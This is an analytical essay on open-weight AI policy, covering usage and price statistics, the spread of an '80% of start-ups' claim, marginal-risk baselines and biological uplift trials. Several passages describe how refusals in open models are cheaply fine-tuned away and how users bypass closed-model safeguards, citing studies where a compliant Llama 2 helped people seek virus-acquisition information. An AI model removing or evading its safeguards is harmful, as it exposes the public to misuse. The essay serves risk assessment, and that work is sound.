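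Another comparison is between AI researchers in academia and industry. Google and OpenAI employees already had powerful in-house models when LLaMA came out, while most academics did not, so if access to the weights mattered, activity should have risen more at universities. Habibi's main estimates are increases of 135% for academics and 89% for industry researchers. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is well within the margin of error, and his industry group mixes companies with and without their own models. The same approach would work for safety research. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, while testing how it answers questions usually does not. If openness helped safety research, a release should increase the first kind of work more than the second, whereas a general rise in interest in AI safety would increase both.

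## Adoption, price and survey figures

Until researchers make comparisons like these, people on both sides will mostly cite figures on how many people use open models and what they pay. These figures are recent and easy to find, but they measure different things, and several come from investors or companies that sell models.

### What each measure counts

Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models it hosts, but these count requests for a model's files, not the people who use it. A company that sets up fresh test machines every night may download the same model 365 times a year, while another may download it once and use that copy to serve a million customers. Closed models have no downloads, so the counts can only compare open models with one another.

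*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, ranks the most downloaded models from 8 November to 8 December 2025. The top model was a video-captioning tool from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. A few automated systems labelling large video collections could have put it there, but the download counts do not show whether that happened.

OpenRouter counts tokens, which is closer to measuring use, but token counts don't measure how much work gets done. An AI agent that sends a 10,000-token document back to the model at each of 50 steps uses 500,000 tokens on one document. Tokens also count equally whatever they are used for. In *The Bifurcation in the AI Market*, Tunguz (2025) saw two groups in OpenRouter's data: businesses paying for precise coding and consumers using free models for role-play. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run open models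 on their own machines, which lowers open models' share, and nearly all of OpenAI's direct sales, which raises it.

Business spending figures cover money paid for access to models. A bank that runs an open model privately pays for chips and electricity instead, so its use may not appear at all. This omission could matter a lot because Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries. At large companies outside those industries, Kulp found them "far from the norm" in August.

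Surveys can reach private users, but many measure plans rather than current use. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 58% of the 259 executives who answered one question expected to use open-weight models more (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026). That figure counts an executive who plans a second small trial the same as one who plans to move a whole business. Scott Likens of PwC told Kulp that open-weight models were among the top three subjects his clients raised, but that he did not yet see companies using them at scale.

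### Three shares that seem to conflict

Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. A year later, Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put open models' share at 69.1%. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers at roughly 88% of American enterprises' API use. All three figures could be right because they cover different dates or different users.

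| Figure | Period | Whose use | Unit | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, nearly 80% | May to September 2025 | OpenRouter customers | Tokens | OpenRouter |
| Open models, 69.1% | One week in mid-2026 | OpenRouter customers | Tokens, counting only models identified by name | OpenRouter |
| Three providers, 88% | 2025 | American enterprises | Apparently money | Menlo Ventures |

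The first two figures describe the same platform at different times, and much of the difference is probably real change. A separate tally of OpenRouter's data, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), found a 60–40 split in favour of closed models in March and the reverse by mid-June. It covers only the ten largest labs and sorts tokens by lab, so it doesn't separate open from closed models at a company such as OpenAI, which makes both. Differences like these may explain why its share for open models is about nine points lower than Tunguz's. Timing also matters, because developers rush to test new releases, which can distort a single week's figures.

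Use of both open and closed models grew, and use of open models grew faster. The tally covers about 6 trillion tokens a day, so closed models' 40% share is about 2.4 trillion. All of OpenRouter handled little more than a trillion a day in late 2025.

The 88% comes from the same Menlo report that put Anthropic at 40% of business spending on models and OpenAI at 27%, which leaves 21% for the third provider. It therefore appears to be a share of spending, although the World Economic Forum article calls it usage. Open models are cheaper, so their share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. At the average prices Nagle and Yue recorded in 2025, a 69.1% share of tokens would be about 22% of spending.

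Interested parties supplied or passed on much of this data. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the World Economic Forum article, works for Reflection, which signed the July letter. He describes the 88% as an estimate for American enterprises, but the page's summary for search engines omits both qualifications and reads "Three providers control 88% of enterprise AI API usage". On the other side of the comparison, *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), from the investment firm Wing VC, treats OpenRouter traffic as evidence of who supplies "the tokens the world actually runs". Tunguz, however, writes that open models are still a fraction of total use.

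### Do open models lower prices?

The claim that open models lower prices could mean that a buyer who switches to an open model pays less, or that open models force closed developers to charge less. Most of the evidence concerns the first meaning. Luong reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a combined benchmark, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

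Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI compared the cost of a finished task, which accounts for some models needing more tokens than others. They asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. The two best results came from Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99, according to an extract in the blog post *Small Is Beautiful* (2026). The comparison covers only one task, and Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model. Kimi K3 would save a buyer far less when compared with the closed models nearest to it in price.

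Openness may not explain the whole price gap between open and closed models. The cheap open models are mostly Chinese, and Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that Beijing subsidises access to models. A closed Chinese model might be cheap for the same reasons.

There is less evidence on closed developers' prices. Tunguz observed in December 2025 that these developers had not lost pricing power on OpenRouter, even though open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which handles companies' cards and bills, found that the recent growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But spending can hold steady while prices fall, for example if a price halves and customers buy twice as much. A better test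 would track what closed developers charge for a given level of quality before and after a strong open rival appears. Nagle and Yue's savings estimate doesn't test this, because it holds closed prices fixed.

### Do they reduce concentration?

Kostanyan cites three firms' 88% share of the American enterprise market as a reason to promote open models, since firms with that much of the market can set prices and terms. The figure is good evidence of concentration, but the market became this concentrated while open weights were free to download, so it isn't evidence that open models reduce concentration. Open models may still have helped, since the three firms might have had 95% without them, but we can't tell from a single year's share.

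OpenRouter's usage data is better evidence of competition. Tunguz describes how DeepSeek's early lead among open models passed to MiniMax and Kimi, and how later releases from Alibaba, Tencent and others changed the order again, so customers evidently could switch and did. Nearly all of these developers are Chinese, though, so usage can spread across more companies while becoming more concentrated in one country. Similarly, a customer who rents an open model from a large cloud company has more models to choose from but still depends on the cloud company.

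### How a guess became a statistic

The claim that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models goes back to one remark. In August 2025 *The Economist* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, in a passage about entrepreneurs who pitch to his firm. "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model," he said. This was an investor's guess about the companies he meets, and it is unclear from the quotation who "they" are. If Casado meant only start-ups that use open models, and a quarter of start-ups do, then 20% of all start-ups would be using Chinese open models.

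The claim grew broader as people repeated it. In November, VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) gave the figure as "up to 80%" of pitches and specified that the start-ups were American. The headline of Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* omitted both that the figure was a guess and that it referred to one firm's pitches. In March 2026, Luong kept the words "rough estimate" but applied the figure to all US start-ups and wrote that they used Chinese models to develop their own versions. Her only reference for the number is the article in *The Economist*, but Quartz, reporting on her paper, attributed it to "some estimates".

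In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, cited Luong's paper as estimating that almost four in five American start-ups base their applications on Chinese models. The claim began as a remark about AI companies seeking money from one investor. By July it covered every start-up in the country and carried the authority of a government commission, although nobody who made or repeated it had surveyed any start-ups.

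Some American companies build on Chinese models. Tunguz describes how the coding company Cursor based a model on Kimi K2.5 and priced it at an eighth of what leading models cost. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and previously customised closed models, built its latest model on Kimi K3. These cases show that building on Chinese models is commercially workable, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require asking a random sample of start-ups which models they use and for how much of their work.

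### Would restrictions hand leadership to China?

Download counts are stronger evidence that Chinese developers lead in open models than the 80% claim is. In a study by MIT and Hugging Face, which VC Cafe cites from the *Financial Times*, Chinese developers had 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year and American developers had 15.8%. In Bloomberg's figures from summer 2026, Chinese models had 41.4% of downloads of generative models, five points more than American models. The two sources count different sets of models, so the difference between 17% and 41.4% doesn't establish a trend. Both classify models by where the developer is based, so neither shows where the users are.

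Brookings argues that American rules penalising open-weight models would cede leadership in them to other countries. Such rules could widen the gap, but they did not cause it, because Chinese developers took the lead while American companies were free to release whatever they liked. Tunguz notes that Meta turned to closed models in 2025, and that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. Gradient Flow adds that American releases were smaller and often had restrictive licences.

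How much they would widen it depends on where the users of American open models would go. Suppose a rule leads a company to withdraw a model with 1,000 business users. If 800 of them switch to a Chinese open model, the argument is strong, but if they switch to an American closed model, China gains little. Kharazian's finding that new buyers still choose the established American labs is weak evidence for the second outcome, because people who have already chosen an open model may have different needs. Researchers could get better evidence from Meta's retreat by recording what developers who had built on its Llama models used next.

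Politicians respond differently to the same worry about Chinese models. Cotton wants to bar government contractors from using them while supporting American open models. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) blames the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to advanced American models for pushing customers towards Chinese open weights. Even if the download figures are accurate, they don't show which of these policies would change what people use.

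### The Business Software Alliance's appeal

On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across industries, according to Dille. In the one-sentence summary on its website, BSA offers no data and says that a healthy AI ecosystem depends on both open and closed models and on the freedom to choose between them.

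That sentence is nearly identical to one in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), an August post that makes the group's case at greater length. The post lists six benefits, including lower costs, competition and stronger cybersecurity, but gives no figure or source for any of them. It also predicts that restrictions "would raise costs, reduce competition, and limit the value AI can deliver".

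BSA (2026) describes itself as a trade association for the enterprise software industry. Its members build products on both open and closed models, so they gain from cheap models of either kind. They have less reason than a chip maker or a closed lab to favour one side, but a restriction would still do them some harm.

BSA attributes the savings to companies matching each task to a suitable model instead of sending everything to the most expensive one. This is sensible, but companies can do the same with cheap closed models. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching from open models to these would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by at most 3.5%. BSA's members could show whether their own costs would rise by more, since they know which tasks they run on open models, what they pay, and what a replacement would cost. An independent auditor could check a sample of their bills.

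BSA also asks for government guidance on verifying where a model came from, and for federal buyers to judge products on performance and security. These requests need much less evidence, because both could be worthwhile even if open models saved companies nothing.

### What a usage share is good for

A usage share helps a government find the people a policy would affect. If a popular model had a security flaw, download and token data would help officials judge how urgently to warn users. Repeated measurements on one platform also show whether its customers are changing their habits, if the method stays the same.

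A share does not measure how much users would lose under a restriction. Two companies might each send a billion tokens a month to the same Chinese model. One could replace it in an afternoon by changing a line in its settings, while the other has spent a year fine-tuning it and would have to start again. The two count equally in the token data, but the second contributes much more to B, the benefits that a restriction gives up. A high share among businesses also does not help to estimate s, which depends on what criminals would use instead.

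The disclosure rule that officials were considering in November would at least replace Casado's guess with a count of companies. To estimate the cost of a ban, officials would also have to ask each company what it uses the model for and how much time and money replacing it would take.

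## Marginal-risk analysis and the choice of baseline

To weigh the benefits of open models against their risks, a government needs to know both what the models are worth to their users and Δp, the amount by which a release raises the chance of serious harm. The most influential method for judging Δp comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

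A model's capabilities alone are not enough to establish its marginal risk. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but much of that information is also on the internet. Two researchers who agree about everything the model does may therefore disagree about whether it is dangerous or harmless.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. Their method has six steps, illustrated here with email fraud, in which criminals send personalised messages to trick employees into transferring money.

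1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst describes the misuse, how it would work and who would attempt it. A lone fraudster and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* This means finding out how much fraudsters already steal this way without open models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Email providers filter suspicious messages, and operating systems warn users about unsafe files.
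4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* If filters catch fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them, better prose adds little. If a model lets one criminal hold a thousand convincing conversations at once, it may add a lot.
5. *Consider how easily defenders could respond.* Companies could confirm large transfers by telephone, and the same models might help to detect fraud.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One assumption might be that writing the messages was ever the hard part of the fraud.

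### What the 2024 survey found

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed every step. Of the other six, four offered no adequate evidence that open models added to the risk, and two offered some.

| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | Other main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised email scams | None | How well existing defences work; assumptions |
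| Malware | None | Who the attackers are; how common such attacks already are; assumptions |
| Disinformation | None beyond cheaper writing | How well existing defences work |
| Biological weapons | None | The risk without AI; whether the proposed defences would work; assumptions |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some | The harm such scams already do; how well defences work |
| Sexual images made without consent | Some, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop | Existing defences; assumptions |
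| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | None |

The survey covers seven papers published between 2019 and 2023, and a different selection might have produced different results. Kapoor and colleagues also included papers that had not tried to compare open models with anything else. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot by itself establish that open models increase the risk. An incomplete analysis also cannot establish that the risk is low.

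They then worked through two cases themselves. In the first, they judged the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws to be low. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. Restricting people to closed models might not have helped much, because looking for flaws is also ordinary security work. When they showed vulnerable code to ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both models spotted the error.

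They judged the marginal risk considerable in the second case, sexual images of real people made without their consent, which already had documented victims. Users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, and then anyone could use the result without the skill that Photoshop requires. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get around the blocks.

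The 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which release or host open models. The conclusion about sexual images went against those companies' interests, which makes it harder to dismiss the method as a way of excusing the open release of models.

Both verdicts apply to the models of early 2024. The one on software flaws also depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The cyber tests that the House committees cite in 2026 are a reason to redo that analysis, even if it was sound at the time.

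### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

The US government used the same approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had commissioned by executive order. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for large general-purpose models than for other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models.
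- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

NTIA found it hard to assess any risk or benefit against all three conditions with the evidence then available. It concluded that no current model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills. It thought help with phishing and other deception might be the largest near-term risk.

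NTIA therefore concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not rule out that they could be justified in the future. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering some of the missing evidence. But NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence was risky. Most research concerns models that are already public, so proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released and could not be withdrawn.

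Its answer was to look for early warnings. The government would keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones, and for each risk choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each, and possible responses. For biological weapons, an agency might track closed models' test scores and the availability of certain laboratory materials. If either crossed its threshold, the agency would consider restricting the release of weights or tightening controls on the materials.

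NTIA treated the abilities of closed models as the most obvious early warning, because open models tend to reach the same level later. It called the delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. It warned against relying on a model's size, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

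President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but governments have since made some of the measurements that NTIA wanted. Britain, for example, estimated the runway for cyber capability at four to seven months. Trump's order of June 2026 also called for classified cyber tests, but these cover only one of the risks on NTIA's list. Most legislatures cannot pass a law in four to seven months, so a government would need to have its response ready before a closed model crossed the threshold.

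### One release, seven baselines

Every estimate of marginal risk depends on a baseline, the state of the world that the analyst compares the release with. In a hypothetical test, people with some scientific training try to plan a dangerous experiment, and experts judge whether each plan would work. With the help of a new open-weight model, 40% succeed. The table compares that result with seven baselines.

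| Baseline | Success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 5% | 35 points |
| Web search | 10% | 30 points |
| Best model at the end of 2023 | 15% | 25 points |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 17% | 23 points |
| The developer's previous model | 30% | 10 points |
| Best open-weight competitor | 38% | 2 points |
| Best closed model, without its safeguards | 45% | None (5 points lower) |

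The developer could say that its model adds two percentage points, a critic could say it adds 35, and both would be reporting the test accurately. Readers often cannot tell which baseline a company has used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that exclude modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use.

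OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how marginal risk depends on the baseline. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting involved in hazardous biology. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which were both already downloadable. Compared with those two models, the release added little. Compared with OpenAI's closed model, it made nearly the same ability available without monitoring or account bans. Compared with GPT-2, the last language model whose weights OpenAI had released, in 2019, almost everything it could do was new.

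### Matching the baseline to the decision

The right baseline is the world as it would be if the government or company decided the other way. For a single release, that world includes every model people could obtain anyway. In the invented test, if the new model were blocked, its would-be users could still turn to the best open-weight competitor, provided they know about it and can run it. In that case, the relevant figure is two points.

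A government deciding on a rule for all future open releases needs a different baseline, because the rule would also cover next year's competitors. It should compare a world with all those releases to one with only the models that people have already downloaded. NTIA's third condition fits this decision. If the government is deciding how much to spend on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, it needs to know the total risk, because an attacker can use any available tool.

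A company acting alone has to take its competitors' models as given, but a government that can regulate several developers at once does not. If the government reviews each release separately, using the other developers' models as the baseline, it may find that no single release adds much risk.

The choice of baseline also affects *s*, the share of the added risk that a restriction would prevent. Measuring Δp against existing open models already accounts for people switching to them, so lowering *s* because criminals could use those models would count the same substitution twice. With this baseline, *s* should reflect only other things that would weaken the restriction, such as leaked copies of the restricted model or equivalent models that appear later.

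### Ten small increases

Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the risk by 5% over the level just before it. After the last release, the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the starting level.

| Number of releases | Risk, if the start is 100 | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
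| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

A regulator that blocks any release adding more than 10% to the current level of risk would allow ten successive releases that each add 5%, and would go on allowing such releases indefinitely. If it measured the total increase from the starting level and applied the same 10% limit, it would block the second release, which would bring the total to 10.25%. Measurement error also accumulates. If each release actually added 8% but testers kept reporting 5%, the risk would more than double after ten releases.

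The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes a trade-off between fixed and moving baselines in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to what others have released, but it allows risk to escalate gradually, which the report calls "risk creep".

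A 63% increase in risk from ten releases may be acceptable. If the risk started at one in a million, it is still below two in a million. And if the benefits of each release exceed the expected loss it adds, the benefits of all ten exceed the total added loss, provided the analyst counts only new benefits each time. The danger is in approving releases just because each increase is small, without checking what society gains in return. A society may also have a limit on the total risk it will accept, and a series of separate approvals can exceed it.

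### Comparing with a competitor

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to other companies' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another that lacks them.

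Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company would need to know what its competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but companies struggle to establish either even for their own models. Even with perfect information, the overall risk stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. The argument also fails for accidents, because more people will receive harmful medical advice if two chatbots give it instead of one.

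Meta's policy at the time had a particularly demanding test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally capable models could each make the same attack possible, neither would be necessary for it, so neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

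The forum post *marginal risk is bs* complains more broadly that the concept has become an accepted way to justify dangerous development. Some commenters disagree about how much smaller one developer's marginal risk is than the total. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk.

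Other industries use comparisons without this problem. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so standards can rise over time but should not fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Comparing a closed model with open ones is easier to justify when a company is deciding how securely to guard its weights. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a thief gains little by stealing the closed one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison for decisions about securing weights. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

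### Comparing with closed models

The two rows for closed models in the invented test differ by 28 percentage points. With its safeguards removed, the closed model gives a 45% success rate. If one person in five gets past the safeguards and the others fall back on web search, the rate is 17% (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10%). An analyst who treats the closed model as fully available to criminals will conclude that the open release adds nothing. One who assumes that the closed model's safeguards always work will compare the release with web search alone and conclude that it adds 30 points.

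The choice of figure should depend on evidence of how often people get past safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, because users can sometimes defeat their safeguards or fine-tune them away. NTIA accepts this, but adds that closed developers can screen what users send to a model and add safety data when customers fine-tune it. Neither method works reliably once people have the weights. The rate at which people get past safeguards also changes as the safeguards improve, and it is surely higher for experts than for novices.

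A fair comparison must also test the open model in the form criminals would use, with its refusals removed and additional training for the harmful task. Testers will underestimate the added risk if they compare the open model as released with a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed.

### Counting benefits the same way

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the added benefits or count what would be lost by not releasing it. NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks, which avoids the common mistake of comparing a total with a marginal amount. Comparing the total benefit of open models with the marginal risk of one release almost always favours release, while comparing the total risk from AI with the benefit of a single model almost always favours restriction.

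Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers could save $24.8 billion by switching to open models, but that losing the open models they already use would cost them at most $1.23 billion a year. The gap shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Even the smaller figure covers all open models on the market. If users can already download nine similar models, a tenth may add very little to B, just as it may add very little to Δp.

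### The burden on those who warn

Kapoor and colleagues' survey treats a missing comparison with existing technology as a gap in the case for danger. Someone warning about a future model cannot completely fill that gap, because nobody can test the model yet. A government that demands a complete analysis before acting has therefore decided to allow the model's release first.

The best reply is that a claim of *low* marginal risk needs the same six steps. Kapoor and colleagues reached their own verdict on software flaws partly because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models in this way. That is weak evidence, since users of private copies leave few traces. Kapoor and colleagues also gave positive reasons, such as the older tools and the advantages for defenders, but "probably low, for these reasons" would have been a safer conclusion than "low". They acknowledge that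 the method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Practice in 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one way to assess open models, but warn that estimating it is complex and depends on the setting. They also warn that several increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even if each looks acceptable. Before a model is released, there is no established way to check its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as still unclear, citing Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper.

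Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to turn marginal-risk analysis into a procedure in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models, and say that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. They cite the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, for that statement, so it covers evaluations only up to that date. Repeating the 2024 survey with the safety documents that developers now publish would show whether practice has improved.

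The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. Z.AI has an interest in rules that allow open releases, although the framework would also constrain the company. Tse and colleagues advise developers to assume that a well-resourced group will modify the model, and to set stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also describe how Z.AI handled GLM-5.3 in August. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and planned to publish the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

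One proposal would set the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below would get lighter checks. This saves effort on weak models, but it reintroduces a baseline that moves as closed models improve. Suppose the best closed model completes 60% of a set of cyberattacks in January and 95% in December. An open model that completes 60% would face standard tests in January but might qualify for lighter checks in December, even though it could do just as much damage as before.

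Tse and colleagues limit this problem by keeping fixed red lines for unacceptable outcomes and asking developers to review regularly whether successive releases have changed the total risk. The fixed lines help only if testers notice when a model crosses one, which is less likely with lighter checks.

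## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

The most direct way to measure what a model adds to existing tools is an uplift trial. Researchers give everyone the same task and, ideally, assign them to two groups at random. One group uses a model and the internet, the other uses only the internet, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use substitutes, such as written plans that experts score, exam-style questions, or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

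Nearly all of these trials use web search as the baseline for marginal risk. They measure how much a model helps, but not the harm that becomes possible when anyone can download it.

### Early studies and what people concluded from them

The study that dealt most directly with open weights had no control group. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students, to find out how someone could obtain a historical pandemic virus. Each participant put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. The version that still had its safeguards almost always refused, while the one that outside developers had fine-tuned to comply with any request almost always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had all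 the necessary information, though one person came close.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for resulting catastrophes. The study supports one step of that argument, that removing refusals is cheap. Fine-tuning the compliant version cost about $200, while training Llama 2 cost millions. The study can't show that participants learned more than they would have with a search engine, because nobody worked without a model. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to find and understand. That speedup is plausible, but a control group could have measured it.

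In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 teams of researchers to play attackers and write plans over seven weeks. They randomly assigned four teams to a control group with only the internet and eleven to use the internet plus one of two models from summer 2023. Eight experts scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the report concluded that models at the time could not help plan a biological attack.

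Four control teams are too few to support a conclusion that strong. By a rough calculation, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if access to a model raised scores by more than one and a half standard deviations (a measure of the spread between teams). That spread was probably wide, since Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the members' skills and approach mattered more than access to a model. They recommended using more teams in future.

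OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to work with or without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The experts had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and this, rather than their expertise, may explain their larger gain.

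OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had tested several outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people. The more differences researchers test, the more likely it is that one will look large by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. It also warns that the stricter standard guards against false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake in safety testing.

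Meta used a similar trial to help justify releasing Llama 3 openly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes teams of two who spent six hours writing plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks, with or without the model. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing it carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks. Since nobody can recall released weights, it matters how large an effect such a trial could have missed.

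### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose 5% of people complete a task without a model and 10% complete it with one. To have 80% power under the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each group is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, which is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375. Dividing by the square of the difference, 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 people per group.

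| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | About 8,200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |

The second and fourth rows both show a doubling of the success rate, but detecting the doubling from 5% takes more than five times as many people, because success is rare in both groups. Dangerous work is hard, so trials of it tend to have low success rates.

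A trial with 75 people per group and a 5% success rate in the control group would therefore usually miss a doubling. If it finds no statistically significant effect, a government can reasonably rule out a very large effect, such as a rise to 30%, but not a doubling, which would roughly double the expected loss from whatever attempts people make. The trial's weakness is also no reason to assume that the effect exists. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant.

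### The Active Site laboratory trial

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so some researchers have tested people in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared novices using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with novices using the internet alone, but the pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

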